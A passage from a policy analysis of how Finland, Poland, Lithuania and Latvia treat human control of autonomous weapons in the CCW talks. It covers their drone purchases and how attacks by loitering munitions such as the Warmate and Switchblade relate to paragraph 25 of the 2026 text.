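If an armed Insta drone works like an ordinary FPV drone, it raises few difficulties and would fall outside the characterisation in paragraph 25. The pilot picks the target and can abort until shortly before impact, and a drone that loses its link cannot choose another target. The battery limits how far and how long the drone flies, and the pilot's orders set the type of target.

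If the army added terminal guidance, the second and third answers would change. Finland's 2024 footnote permits a drone to finish its attack without a link if the pilot has chosen the truck. If the lock breaks and the software picks a similar truck nearby, it is less clear whether this is a "substantial modification" of the mission, which a person would have to approve.

The heavy drones of 2027 could carry bombs, supplies or sensors. When a drone drops a bomb and flies home, the operator aims the bomb and decides when to release it. Nobody can stop it after that, but it falls for only a few seconds. Human control is more likely to weaken if each operator flies several drones at once, as Lasar's Group has done and Finnish crews trained by Ukrainians may want to do.

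Armies also use the Anafi UKR to designate targets, though the drone does not carry out the attack itself. Its operator finds a vehicle, and an artillery officer decides whether to fire. Two people may therefore have judged the target shortly before the shell lands.

### Why Finland backs negotiations more openly

Finland's diplomatic tradition is the obvious explanation for its support for negotiations. Finland has joined all five CCW protocols, according to the Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *Arms control and disarmament*, and Haavisto told parliament that the GGE had met informally in 2019 on Finland's initiative. Two days after the nine-state statement of November 2022, Finland attended the adoption in Dublin of a political declaration on explosive weapons in populated areas. Its delegate congratulated Ireland on the result and said it showed that the rules-based system was resilient (*Suomen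 puheenvuoro EWIPA-julistuksen hyväksymistilaisuudessa*, 2022).

Despite its diplomatic tradition, Finland left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which the ministry said "has proved its effectiveness". Finland seems willing to give up an arms control commitment when it thinks the military disadvantage is too great. That tradition may explain why Finland takes part in drafting, but not why it seems to find the likely result acceptable.

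Finland's late entry into NATO explains less. Finland was militarily non-allied when it adopted the goal of a ban in 2019, and a country outside an alliance may have found it easier to differ from Washington. But if that were the main reason, Finland should have moved towards the Baltic states' position after joining in April 2023. Instead, as a member, it supported negotiations in May 2024, voted yes that December and joined the call of September 2025. The group of nine also consisted mostly of long-standing allies, so NATO membership does not prevent a country from supporting a two-tier approach.

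The third explanation is that an army built on artillery and reservists needs autonomous weapons less. Finland is investing in artillery. Janes reports that it is buying more K9 howitzers and quotes Defence Minister Antti Häkkänen calling sufficient artillery ammunition one of the cornerstones of the army's performance. A large reserve also provides drone pilots, which reduces the pressure to replace them with software. But Estonia and Poland use the K9 too, and Estonia also relies on conscripts and reservists. Both countries abstained in 2024. Finland told the UN in 2025 that technology can make up for smaller numbers, so it does not assume that its reservists and guns are enough.

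The most convincing explanation is that Finland expects a treaty to forbid very little that it wants. The treaty's first tier would cover weapons that no Finnish commander has asked for, and its second tier would permit munitions that fly without a link to an operator. Finland says that regulation is "necessary to enable the development and use" of lawful new technology. On this view, rules protect buyers by making clear which weapons are acceptable.

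Creutz thinks Poland, Romania and the Baltic states probably abstained to keep all options open against Russia. This explanation fits the 2024 vote, but not 2025, when the Baltic states almost certainly went back to voting yes. Finland has the same interest, but believes it can keep its options open within an agreement.

Estonia's position is the main objection to this explanation. Estonia helped to write the 2018 paper, which already stated that control does not require a person at the moment of attack, so it could have interpreted a future treaty just as generously. The two countries differ on whether new rules are needed at all. Finland argues that states need further regulation to clarify how IHL applies because technology is developing so fast. Its diplomatic tradition probably also makes it more confident that negotiators can write rules it could accept.

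The negotiators may still write stricter terms. If the draft of 2027 and 2028 went further than Moyes and required that a person be able to intervene after the launch of every weapon, it would conflict with Finland's footnote on constant connection and could rule out drones that finish an attack after losing their link.

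## Poland: the largest buyer and its case for existing law

Poland has ordered many more drones than Finland or Estonia and has published much less about how people should control them. Its diplomats ask states to respect existing humanitarian law and warn against regulating too much. Poland has not rejected a treaty on autonomous weapons, but it abstained on the General Assembly's 2024 and 2025 resolutions on the subject.

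### From human control to state control

At a CCW expert meeting in April 2015, Polish diplomats suggested that governments could also understand meaningful human control as "meaningful state control". They argued that a state is always responsible for what its armed forces do, including how they use their weapons. This argument addresses who is responsible for an attack more than who controls it. If an army sends a hundred munitions to search a district for trucks, the state is responsible for every hit, even though no officer has seen any of the trucks.

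Krzysztof Szczerski, Poland's ambassador to the UN in New York, used similar wording ten years later at an Arria-formula meeting, an informal gathering convened by members of the Security Council. The Polish government's *Poland participates in the UN Security Council Arria-formula meeting on AI* (2025) has the full speech. Szczerski said that "states must maintain control over use of force decisions" because AI systems are prone to errors and manipulation. He did not mention commanders or operators. A defence ministry could claim to meet this standard by approving the rules of engagement, but that would not address the errors he gave as his reason, because officials in Warsaw could not notice that a drone had mistaken a tractor for a tank.

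Szczerski also wanted states to "spare no effort" to establish international rules on AI. Much of the speech dealt with disinformation, public services and economic development, so it is weak evidence that Poland wants a weapons treaty.

Nine days before the speech, Poland had sent the UN its views on military AI under General Assembly resolution 79/239 of December 2024. Poland (2025) asked for "human-centric, accountable, safe, secure and trustworthy" systems that comply with international law, and for attention to the dangers of unintended escalation and of AI's effect on weapons of mass destruction. It supported more dialogue and the exchange of national experience, and was open to "prospective multilateral arrangements", but said the discussion "should not lead to over-regulation", so that the technology could develop responsibly and stably.

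Poland's submission is about a page and a half long and does not contain the words "autonomous" or "control". Poland does not define "human-centric" or say which rules it would consider over-regulation. Requiring a person to approve every target would certainly restrict drone makers. Requiring target-recognition software to be tested before it is fielded would restrict them much less, and Poland may well accept that already. Finland, in its submission under the same resolution, at least explained why a smaller army wants autonomous systems.

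In the First Committee that October, Poland (2025) called the CCW a key instrument for strengthening humanitarian law. Its delegate wanted states to use the forum to agree on principles that would let them develop their defences while meeting the "overarching obligation to protect human life". The speech opened with the Russian drones that had entered Polish airspace a month earlier and also covered nuclear and chemical weapons, but did not mention autonomous ones.

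The most specific wording on human control that Poland supports is the European Union's. In a paper for the CCW parties' annual meeting in November 2025, the European Union (2025) emphasised that states must retain "context-appropriate human judgment and control" over lethal autonomous weapons and that people must remain accountable for the use of force. Poland abstained again in the General Assembly within weeks, so it can accept this wording without supporting a text that points towards negotiations.

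A Polish ambassador, Zbigniew Czech, chaired the November 2022 meeting of the CCW parties in Geneva. At the 2024 meeting, Poland was the only one of the five Eastern flank states to speak in the debate on autonomous weapons, according to the speakers' list in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2024 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties* (2024). The list does not record what the delegates said. Türkiye, Egypt and the ICRC submitted working papers when the GGE negotiated its final text in 2026, but Poland submitted none of its own, judging by the documents that the UN's disarmament office lists for the session (UNODA, 2026).

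### Why Poland hesitates over a treaty

Poland preferred the CCW even before the invasion of Ukraine. In *Protecting Civilians in Urban Warfare*, its text for the November 2019 Geneva consultations on explosive weapons in towns and cities, Poland argued that states should keep in mind whom an initiative primarily addresses, since the concern does not apply equally to everyone. Poland did not object to the subject itself, having joined statements expressing alarm about these weapons, but it seems to have worried that new commitments would constrain careful armies without affecting the worst offenders.

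Poland has already been bound by an arms treaty that Russia never joined, the ban on anti-personnel mines. It ratified the treaty in 2012 and has since decided to leave. Explaining its 2025 vote on the mine ban resolution, Poland said that Russia's war close to its borders had profoundly changed its security environment. This experience gives Poland reason to be wary of another treaty that Russia might not join. *The Warsaw Institute Review* treats a ban on autonomous weapons as a similar choice, in which Poland might back the ban knowing that Russia may not consider itself bound.

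Supporters of a treaty can answer that the mine ban worked for many countries even though Russia, China and the United States did not join. A treaty can also affect governments that never sign it, through suppliers and allies that do.

*Regulation of Autonomous Weapons Faces Challenges* (2023), published by the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), a state-funded think tank, describes Poland's position more precisely than Polish diplomats have. It places Poland among the states that preferred to define basic standards, as distinct from those that saw no need for further regulation, such as Israel, Russia and the United Kingdom. The standards could take the form of a CCW protocol, a political declaration or a code of conduct, but PISM does not say which Poland favoured.

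PISM thought that existing humanitarian law and the rules on state responsibility already cover autonomous weapons, and that as many states as possible should confirm this. It advised Poland to work on a common interpretation with European and North American partners first, because Russia was blocking the CCW. It argued that Poland, as a possible target of such weapons, would gain from clearer law. Its point about Russia is now out of date, because Russia joined the consensus on the set of elements in September 2026.

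Poland prefers existing law, clarified by agreed principles, and wants any further work to stay in the CCW. Its second abstention suggests that it is reluctant to commit to a treaty in advance, but its statements do not rule out joining one that the major military powers also accepted.

### Kulesza on the Potsdam Call

Joanna Kulesza, a Polish scholar of international law, has asked for more than this. In October 2025 she analysed the Potsdam Call on Autonomous Weapon Systems for the Casimir Pulaski Foundation, a Warsaw think tank. Scientists, diplomats and lawyers issued the Call that August, 80 years after Hiroshima and the Potsdam Conference, and submitted it to the UN Secretary-General. They demanded meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions and more international dialogue on regulation, but did not insist on a total ban.

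Kulesza compares the Call with the Russell–Einstein Manifesto of 1955, in which leading scientists warned of nuclear war. She acknowledges that autonomous weapons are not weapons of mass destruction, but worries that their speed and the ease of using them in large numbers could lower the threshold for using force. She sees three risks for Poland in unregulated use, namely unintended clashes in the region, friction with NATO and EU obligations, and breaches of humanitarian law. Russian drones have already crossed Poland's border, and an unintended clash could start if a weapon that reacts in seconds fired before anyone had asked whether an intrusion was deliberate.

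She recommends that Poland review the autonomous systems its forces have or plan to buy, and that it write national legal and ethical standards. She also wants more research, public debate, and an active Polish role in the UN and the European Defence Agency.

The review is the most useful of these ideas because Poland could start it now, without waiting for the Geneva talks. Kulesza does not name any Polish weapon, say how much autonomy would call for special rules, or take a position on whether Poland should support a binding treaty. Her disagreement with the government is therefore narrower than it first appears. Both want to apply humanitarian law and continue discussions, but she thinks Poland should also adopt written rules of its own.

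### What Poland has bought

The Armament Agency, which buys equipment for the Polish armed forces, has signed contracts for everything from hand-launched camera drones to large aircraft. The table gives the main orders from 2021 to 2025, with quantities and prices at signing.

| System | Signed | Number | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayraktar TB2, a Turkish armed drone | May 2021 | 24 aircraft in four sets | About US$270 million | Firm order; deliveries began in October 2022 |
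| Gladius, a Polish search-and-strike system | May 2022 | Four batteries | About 2 billion zlotys | Firm order, delivered in stages |
| MQ-9A Reaper, an American reconnaissance drone | October 2022 | Not public | About US$70 million | Lease |
| FlyEye, a small Polish reconnaissance drone | 2024 | About 400 sets, or some 1,700 aircraft | Depends on orders | Framework agreement |
| MQ-9B SkyGuardian, the Reaper's successor | December 2024 | Three aircraft | About US$310 million | Firm order; delivery due in 2027 |
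| Warmate, a Polish loitering munition | May 2025 | About 10,000 | Depends on orders | Framework agreement |

The firm orders and the lease total a little over a billion dollars, about ten times the price of Estonia's loitering munitions. This makes Poland the largest buyer of the three even without the Warmate framework.

The 2025 agreement lets the army order up to 10,000 Warmates in batches over several years. Poland had already signed a contract for up to 1,000 in 2017. Even 10,000 is not a large stock by the standards of the war in Ukraine. By one count, Russia launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones in September 2025, and at that rate 10,000 munitions would last less than five months. The Molniya-2 is cheaper and cruder than the Warmate, so the comparison shows only how quickly a war can use up a stock of that size.

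Most of these systems raise few questions about who chooses the target. A TB2 crew watches the target by camera and keeps a laser on it until the bomb hits. The FlyEye carries no warhead, and Poland bought the MQ-9B for reconnaissance, although it can carry weapons. Both matter here because they find targets for other weapons. The Warmate and the Gladius are harder cases.

### A Warmate attack, from detection to impact

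The Warmate weighs a little over five kilograms and carries a camera and a small warhead. It flies for about an hour and can operate up to about 30 kilometres from its crew. Suppose a FlyEye crew spots a mobile rocket launcher at the edge of a wood, 20 kilometres from a Warmate team.

The FlyEye operator and an officer study the video and agree that the vehicle is a launcher. They pass its position to the Warmate team through Topaz, a Polish fire-control system that connects sensors to weapons. A commander checks the map for houses and orders the attack. The team launches the munition, which flies at 80 kilometres an hour and takes 15 minutes to arrive.

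If the launcher drives away at 40 kilometres an hour as soon as the Warmate takes off, it can be 10 kilometres from the wood when the munition gets there. The commander's judgement about nearby houses would then apply to the wrong place. The FlyEye can solve this by continuing to watch the launcher, provided it is not needed elsewhere or shot down.

When the Warmate arrives, its operator has to find the launcher again on a second camera and decide that it is the same one, or at least another lawful target. The operator marks it and the munition dives. A dive from one kilometre away at 120 kilometres an hour takes 30 seconds. If a portable jammer cuts the signal when the munition is 300 metres from the launcher, the munition has no link to its operator for the last nine seconds.

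People select the target twice, the second time seconds before impact. The operator can abort the attack until the link fails. If it fails after the operator has marked the launcher, tracking software can complete the attack. If it fails earlier, the munition cannot attack unless its software can find a target itself. The battery limits the flight time, so a munition with an hour of battery life that spends 15 minutes flying out could circle for another 45. The commander sets the area, and the type of target depends on what the operator is willing to mark.

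Opponents of a ban argue that commanders stay responsible for autonomous weapons. According to PISM, this argument makes it essential that someone can technically stop the weapon at any time, which is a stricter condition. No one can stop an artillery shell in flight, and even the carefully supervised Warmate has nine seconds in which no one can stop it, so the condition is too strict if taken literally. It makes more sense for a weapon that is still looking for a target, because a crew that cannot stop the search cannot prevent the weapon from choosing the wrong target.

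### Testing it against paragraph 25

The characterisation in paragraph 25 of the text adopted in September 2026 covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a person operating them. A Warmate whose software only follows what the operator has marked cannot identify or select targets, so it is not covered. The same airframe would be covered if WB Group, the manufacturer, added software that recognises launchers and dives on them unprompted. On the Chair's reading, this holds even if crews leave that mode switched off. A software update could therefore quickly change whether thousands of delivered Warmates are covered, without altering their outward appearance.

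The Gladius is more complicated because it consists of several machines. One drone searches, Topaz passes on the target data, and a separate strike drone with a range of about 100 kilometres attacks. Paragraph 25 covers weapons and components together, and the strike drone need not find its own target if the search drone and the software can find it.

Aurel Sari's worry about the phrase "operating together" hardly arises here, because a search drone, fire control and strike drone bought as one system would also meet the narrower wording of the older GGE on LAWS draft. The wording matters more for the FlyEye and the Warmate, which Poland orders under separate contracts. Under the old wording, a lawyer could argue that the Warmate works without the FlyEye, and so leave the FlyEye out. The new wording makes that argument harder to make.

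The Gladius system as a whole still depends on human intervention if an officer must confirm each target, but not if the software can send the strike drone to whatever the search drone classifies as a launcher. Distance also affects the officer's role. At 150 kilometres an hour, a flight of 100 kilometres takes 40 minutes, so an officer who approves an attack at launch knows little about what will be on the road at impact unless somebody is still watching it.

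Falling within paragraph 25 does not make a weapon illegal. According to the ICRC's summary, paragraph 32 of the draft before the final session prohibited the use of weapons whose effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as humanitarian law requires. Paragraph 36 required human judgement and control and listed practical measures for exercising them. Türkiye still referred to both paragraphs on the evening of the adoption. According to the United Nations transcript, it understood paragraph 36(d) to allow autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person had authorised beforehand. On that reading, a Gladius battery could let its software choose among launchers in an empty forest, but doing the same in a suburb might breach paragraph 32.

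The ICRC's proposals would have been stricter. Limiting targets to objects that are military by nature would still allow an autonomous attack on a rocket launcher. The proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would matter more for the Warmate, which can carry a fragmentation warhead for use against soldiers. The ICRC finds it difficult to envisage realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a significant risk of unlawful harm, partly because they may be wounded or surrendering. An operator watching the video might see a soldier raise his hands and divert the munition, but a tracker locked on to a human shape would continue the attack.

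### Drone forces and WB Group

At the start of 2025, the Ministry of National Defence created a drone forces component within the armed forces' General Command, under General Mirosław Bodnar. Ukraine has made its drone troops a separate branch of the military, but the Polish component works across the existing services, which keep their drones and crews. It matters for human control because of training and doctrine, which must specify whether a Warmate operator has to see a target before attacking and what a crew should do when the link fails. These instructions will probably affect more strikes than anything Poland has submitted to the UN, and Kulesza's proposed review would naturally start with them.

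WB Group, a private company based near Warsaw, makes the Warmate, the FlyEye, the Gladius and Topaz. Poland therefore has an advantage over Estonia, which depended on an Israeli manufacturer to explain how its munitions behave. The Polish army can meet the engineers, ask for the test results and have the software changed. The framework agreement also gives it a chance to set conditions for each new batch. A note on UNODA's meeting page for a SIPRI event in March 2026 describes procurement in general as the phase when states specify how people and machines interact and carry out legal reviews. A Polish contract could, for example, require a Warmate to break off its dive if the tracker loses the marked vehicle.

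The state also has a commercial interest in WB. It buys from the company, licenses its exports and, through the state-owned Polish Development Fund, bought a minority stake in 2017. WB has sold Warmates abroad, including to Ukraine and South Korea, and could lose orders under a treaty that restricted transfers or required makers to disclose how their software selects targets. Foreign buyers who face heavy jamming are likely to ask for more autonomy over time.

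Türkiye, another drone exporter, raised such concerns openly when it joined the September consensus, stating that nothing in the text should limit legitimate research and industrial activity or require states to share source code or training data. Poland did not speak at that point, and its warning about over-regulation is the closest it has come to a similar argument. This similarity makes an industrial motive for Poland plausible but does not prove it.

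The timing suggests that exports are not the main reason for Poland's caution. Polish diplomats proposed "meaningful state control" in 2015, two years before the army's first large Warmate contract, and by 2019 they were asking whom new rules on explosive weapons would really address. The threat from Russia explains this caution at least as well as exports do. Exporters may even gain from regulation, since customers who worry about legality will prefer a weapon that clearly meets an agreed standard. Finland makes a similar argument for negotiating.

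The government can fairly say that a person chooses the target in a normal Warmate attack and that Poland has never promised more than compliance with the law. Critics rightly object that this compliance is hard to check from outside. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires Poland to review new weapons, but not to publish the results. If WB delivers a later batch of Warmates with software that picks targets, the case for a new review is strong, because they would be a different weapon despite having the same name.

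## Lithuania and Latvia: few statements in Geneva and many drones

Lithuania and Latvia have rarely spoken individually about autonomous weapons in Geneva, and their clearest statements on the subject date from 2025. Their drone programmes started earlier. Lithuania ordered American loitering munitions in December 2022, and Latvia and the United Kingdom launched an international coalition in February 2024 that supplies drones to Ukraine.

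### The record in Geneva

At the CCW's review conference in December 2016, Ambassador Andrius Krivas supported further talks on autonomous weapons in the hope that states' views would converge, as Lithuania's mission in Geneva reported in *Lithuania made a statement at the 5th Review Conference of CCW*. His statement did not commit Lithuania to any rule.

Lithuania and Latvia both spoke in the opening exchange of the December 2021 review conference, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the Sixth CCW Review Conference*. The list names neither as a speaker in the two main committees, and neither joined the closing statement of dissatisfaction by 16 states, including Finland. Their diplomats may have said more in the negotiations over the text, which the list does not cover. At the 2024 meeting of the parties, Latvia spoke in the general exchange but not in the debate on autonomous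 weapons, and Reaching Critical Will does not list Lithuania as a speaker in either.

In 2024, the UN Secretary-General asked all member states for their views on autonomous weapons. Finland and the EU replied in time for the report to the General Assembly, but Poland and the Baltic states did not. The UN said it would post late replies online.

Lithuania and Latvia appear more often in joint texts. They were among the 70 states behind the *Joint Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) in the First Committee, as were Estonia and Finland. They signed the May 2025 statement in favour of keeping the subject in Geneva, but not the September 2025 call for negotiations. When they add national remarks in the First Committee, they first align themselves with the EU.

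Lithuania and Latvia may have made few statements in Geneva partly because small foreign ministries have few disarmament specialists. That cannot be the only reason, because Estonia has fewer people than either country and wrote a detailed paper on human control in 2018.

### Latvia calls control indispensable

In October 2024 Latvia told the First Committee that it wanted states to deal with autonomous weapons within the CCW (Latvia 2024). It did not mention human control. Within weeks it abstained on the resolution that created the New York forum, which fits the view that the Baltic states objected mainly to the forum.

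A year later Latvia (2025) went further, telling the same committee that "meaningful human control over the use of force is indispensable". This is strong wording for an Eastern flank state, and "meaningful" is the adjective campaigners use. Estonia and Finland had called human control only "likely indispensable" in 2018, and Finland now prefers to speak of "involvement".

But Latvia gave the subject two sentences in a speech mostly about Russia, nuclear weapons and other treaties, and it did not explain what makes control meaningful. Its wording fits both Moyes's idea of control and Estonia's looser one, so it leaves open whether a munition may search for trucks with no link to its crew. Latvia also asked only for consensus on "guiding principles", which is less than the prohibitions and regulations the GGE was already drafting.

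Latvia's foreign minister, Baiba Braže (2025), had addressed the Security Council two weeks earlier. She too wanted guiding principles for military AI, and she warned against halting progress. She contrasted Ukraine, which uses AI to defend itself, with Russia, which uses it as an aggressor. That distinction matters for who is to blame for the war, but humanitarian law sets the same rules for both sides in each strike, so a Ukrainian drone strike on a bus needs the same justification as a Russian one.

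Braže promised to raise military AI during Latvia's term on the Security Council in 2026 and 2027.

### Lithuania wants to restrain the misusers

Lithuania explained its reasoning most fully in an April 2025 submission on military AI (Lithuania, 2025). The submission relies on the non-binding principles in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which Lithuania joined in November 2023, and in NATO's AI strategy. Lithuania warned states against "unnecessary excessive restrictions" on military AI, especially if irresponsible states refuse to accept any. Idarand had made a similar argument in Estonia.

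NATO's principles include reliability, explainability and traceability, which negotiators in Geneva later cut from the set of elements. Lithuania had therefore already made a political commitment to most of what the GGE could not agree to include. It could ask for these qualities in its own contracts whatever happens in Geneva.

Lithuania spoke three more times that autumn. In the Security Council, Lithuania (2025) called AI a cornerstone of deterrence, praised Ukraine for using it to tell combatants from civilians, and asked for human oversight. Oversight is a looser demand than control, because a person can oversee a weapon without choosing its targets. In the First Committee's general debate, Lithuania (2025) wanted states to develop and use autonomous weapons in ways that reinforce compliance with humanitarian law.

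The most revealing of the three came in the committee's debate on conventional weapons, where Lithuania (2025) argued that autonomous weapons, used responsibly, can help states defend themselves with more precision and restraint. It described the task as "not to restrain innovation, but to restrain those who misuse it". None of the four Lithuanian texts contains the phrase "human control".

This argument has some merit. A munition that dives on a tank may endanger fewer civilians than a barrage of shells on the same field, and an army can use the same munition carefully or recklessly. But the argument depends on a careful army being able to predict what its weapon will do.

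Lithuania does not apply the argument consistently either. In the same speech it promised to keep its obligations under the CCW's Amended Protocol II, which restricts mines and booby-traps whoever uses them. It defended leaving the landmine and cluster munitions treaties by pointing to the threat from Russia and did not claim that rules about particular weapons are a mistake.

### The Switchblade order

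The Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence announced the Switchblade contract in December 2022. The Switchblade 600, made by the American company AeroVironment, is a loitering munition with a camera and an anti-tank warhead. Lithuania signed with the US government and was the first foreign buyer. The price of about 45 million euros covers the munitions, launchers, control equipment, a training simulator and maintenance. The ministry did not disclose how many munitions it had ordered, as Army Recognition (2022) noted, so the unit cost is unknown.

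Lithuania was also to get the lighter Switchblade 300. Army Recognition counted it as part of the same contract, but the ministry said it planned to buy it with American military aid. The ministry's account is more reliable, and by that account the Switchblade 300 was an announced purchase, not a firm order.

Deliveries were slow. In December 2023 the head of AeroVironment assured the then defence minister, Arvydas Anušauskas, that the equipment would arrive in 2024, according to the Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence. Daily Baltic's *Lithuania receives first batch of Switchblade 600 combat drones* (2026) reports that the armed forces had received only a first batch by 7 October 2026. That was 46 months after the announcement and around two years after the promised date. Meanwhile, Ukrainian drone units had begun using terminal guidance and fibre-optic cables.

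### Drones from Lithuanian workshops

Small first-person-view drones were cheaper. In September 2024 the government announced an 8-million-euro order from Lithuanian companies, which Defense News (2024) described as a major investment in a low-cost capability. Odessa Journal names the five makers as Dangolakis, RSI Europe, Ltmiltech, Granta Autonomy and Unmanned Defense Systems. The order included more than 2,300 drones for Lithuania's army, worth 3 million euros, and nearly 5,000 for Ukraine, worth 5 million. Including accessories and training, each drone cost roughly 1,300 euros for Lithuania and 1,000 euros for Ukraine.

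Lithuania later promised Ukraine another 4,500 drones for about 5 million euros, according to Shephard Media's *Lithuania to send an extra 4,500 drones to Ukraine despite delivery delays*. In these two rounds, it set aside about four drones for Ukraine for every one it ordered for itself. These figures come from announcements and contracts, and may not match deliveries given the delays in Shephard's headline.

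Granta's model, the GA-10FPV-AI, carries about three kilograms. DroneXL (2024) reports that the drone can fly pre-programmed missions and works where jamming blocks radio and satellite navigation. How much a person decides depends on what "mission" means. If the drone follows a route to a point where a pilot takes over, the pilot chooses the target. If it flies the route and then attacks whatever is at the end, the attack relies on the planner's information, which may be half an hour old. The "AI" in the name does not show which kind the army bought.

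In 2026 the army gathered its drone specialists in a new offensive unit called ANBO, according to LRT's *Lithuanian military is beefing up* (2026). The armed forces had already trained more than 1,000 drone operators, but ANBO is much smaller. Raimundas Vaikšnoras, the commander of the armed forces, wants it to strike targets more than 100 kilometres inside enemy territory, and he mentioned prototypes from Granta and the German company Rheinmetall that have a range of 200 kilometres.

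A 200-kilometre flight takes 80 minutes at 150 kilometres an hour. That matters little if the target is an ammunition depot, but a mobile missile launcher will have moved. To hit one at that distance, the unit would need a satellite link to the drone, another aircraft watching the launcher, or software that finds the launcher on its own. Such software would fall within paragraph 25 of the Geneva text.

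### The Drone Coalition

Latvia proposed the Drone Coalition and coordinates it with the United Kingdom. Its 20 members include Ukraine, Estonia, Lithuania and Poland, according to the Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Drone Coalition*. Finland is not a member. Membership probably has little to do with how states voted in the General Assembly in 2024. The four Eastern flank states that joined are the same four that abstained, but Germany, France and Sweden also joined and had voted yes.

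According to Janes, the founding aim was to supply Ukraine with one million first-person-view drones. The members also want to build up Western drone factories and a supply of parts. The sums ministers quote refer to quite different things.

| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| €1.8 billion | All members' support for Ukraine's drones in 2024 |
| €2.75 billion | Members' pledges for 2025 |
| About €180 million | Payments into the common fund by May 2025 |
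| Almost €54 million | A joint order of 30,000 drones, January 2025 |
| About €24 million | "Autonomously guided" drones from one Latvian company, July 2025 |

The first three figures come from Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone coalition pledges €2.75bn to support Ukraine in 2025* (2025), and the last two from the Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Latvian company wins 24 million euro international Drone Coalition procurement* (2025). The common fund, which the United Kingdom manages, is about 4 per cent of the two-year total. Members spend the rest through their own programmes, and some would presumably have given Ukraine much of that aid without the coalition.

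Latvia paid 20 million euros in 2024, about 1 per cent of that year's total, and delivered nearly 5,000 combat drones. It planned the same sum for 2025 and another 10 million for joint projects with Ukrainian companies. Ukrainska Pravda's *Latvia set to allocate €15m for Drone Capability Coalition in 2026* (2025) reports that Braže announced 15 million for 2026. Latvia's influence therefore comes more from its test range and its part in running the competitions than from its money.

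Two Latvian companies won contracts worth 17 million euros to supply about 12,000 of the 30,000 drones in the January 2025 order. Their drones cost around 1,400 euros each, compared with about 2,050 euros for those from the other three suppliers, though the models may differ.

The July 2025 contract is more important for human control. It seems to have come from a tender that the coalition opened in 2024 for strike drones with "increased autonomous operation capability", in the words of the Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Additional information about the Drone Coalition*. Of the 163 applicants, the organisers evaluated 31 in person and ordered test batches from 14. Six passed the trials in Latvia and went on to a second round in Ukraine, where only one passed.

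Militarnyi's *Latvian Company Wins €24 Million Contract to Supply Ukraine With Drones* reported that the ministry withheld the winner's name for security reasons and that first deliveries were due in autumn 2025. The secrecy is understandable when Russia bombs or sabotages drone factories, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether "autonomously guided" refers to navigation, to terminal guidance after a pilot has chosen a target, or to software that selects targets itself.

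### What Latvia buys for itself

In 2024 the Latvian government put 20 million euros into a programme for its own forces, separate from the 20 million it gave the coalition. It reserved half for purchases from Latvian industry and used part of the rest for infrastructure. In June 2024 it opened a range at the Selonia training area where companies can test drones under jamming.

That December the armed forces signed a 5 million euro contract with Riga-based Origin Robotics, according to sUAS News' *Latvian Armed Forces Invest €5M in Origin’s Cutting-Edge Defense Technology* (2024). The contract probably covers the BEAK, a reusable drone that drops guided munitions, since Latvian units already use it. Latvia has also bought Origin's interceptor drones, and in April 2026 the ministry signed contracts with Brasa Defence Systems, Natrix and LV-Teh for ground robots, according to Polygon Journal's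 *Latvia Confirms Ground Drone Procurement From Three Local Firms* (2026). The army is introducing the robots experimentally and working with the makers as it learns.

The Autonomous Systems Competence Center, which opened in September 2025, combines research, testing and procurement. Soldier Systems reports that the center evaluates the interceptors and works out how the army should use them. If it does the same for strike drones, its staff will have to decide what a crew should do when the link to a drone fails. Soldiers would learn more from that decision than from the 2025 speech about what Latvia means by meaningful control.

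### The Switchblade 600 and the BEAK

| | Switchblade 600 | BEAK |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the target? | The operator, from the video | The operator, from the video |
| Can it attack without a link? | Not public; possible if the software is already tracking a target | Apparently not if it also loses satellite navigation |
| Can a person abort? | Yes, while the link holds | Yes, until the drone releases its munition |
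| What limits apply? | 40 minutes and about 40 km, plus whatever the crew sets | Battery and radio range, plus whatever the crew sets |

Distance is the main difficulty with the Switchblade. If it cruises at 100 kilometres an hour, it needs 24 minutes to cover 40 kilometres and has 16 minutes left to search. A tank that drives off at 30 kilometres an hour could be 12 kilometres away when the Switchblade arrives. According to Army Technology, Lithuania plans to use small vertical-take-off drones for fire control, so a second crew may be able to follow the tank during the flight, as the FlyEye can for Polish Warmate crews.

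AeroVironment advertises a "wave-off" function that lets the operator break off an attack and pick another target, as long as the link works. The Lithuanian ministry's announcements describe the munition's optics, warhead and flight time, but not what it does when jamming cuts the link. If it had software that searched for tanks by itself, it would fall within paragraph 25, though it would probably still comply with the ICRC's proposed limit on targets. That limit would fit the cheap Lithuanian quadcopters less well, because their pilots can fly them into a car or a house as easily as into a tank.

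The BEAK behaves differently under jamming. Army Recognition (2025) describes an anti-jamming receiver for satellite navigation and a ground antenna that follows the drone to keep the signal strong. If the drone completely loses both navigation and communications, it ends its mission and tries to recover itself, with the stated purpose of avoiding its loss over enemy territory. An army saves money by bringing a reusable drone home, and doing so also improves its control over the weapon. A loitering munition destroys itself anyway, so its owner has less reason to call off an attack that might still succeed.

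The description of the BEAK covers only the loss of both signals, so a drone that has lost just its video link might behave differently. The Investment and Development Agency of Latvia says that Origin uses AI and computer vision to make strikes more precise, but it is unclear whether this software steers the munition after release. If it does, it corrects the fall towards a target the operator has chosen. A munition dropped from 200 metres falls for a little over six seconds, so the software has little chance to find a different target, but the operator also has no time to reconsider.

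### What comes back from Ukraine

Supplying Ukraine affects what the two armies ask for at home, and the clearest evidence is in Latvia's tender documents. Latvia tests the attack drones it sends under electronic warfare, because Ukraine expects it, and certifies only those that pass. The same manufacturers use the same range at Selonia to develop drones for Latvia's own army. In May 2024 the ministry offered 600,000 euros in grants for technology to strengthen Latvia's drone capabilities, including alternative navigation systems and swarms. Alternative navigation addresses jammed satellite signals and swarms address a shortage of pilots, both of which Ukrainian crews face every day.

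The Latvian Ministry of Defence launched the 20-million programme arguing that the war calls for domestic drone development. When Latvian and Ukrainian organisations signed agreements to make and test drones together, an official linked the agreements to the need to equip Latvia's forces with the most advanced systems, according to the ministry's *Latvia and Ukrainian industry to jointly develop unmanned systems manufacturing and testing*.

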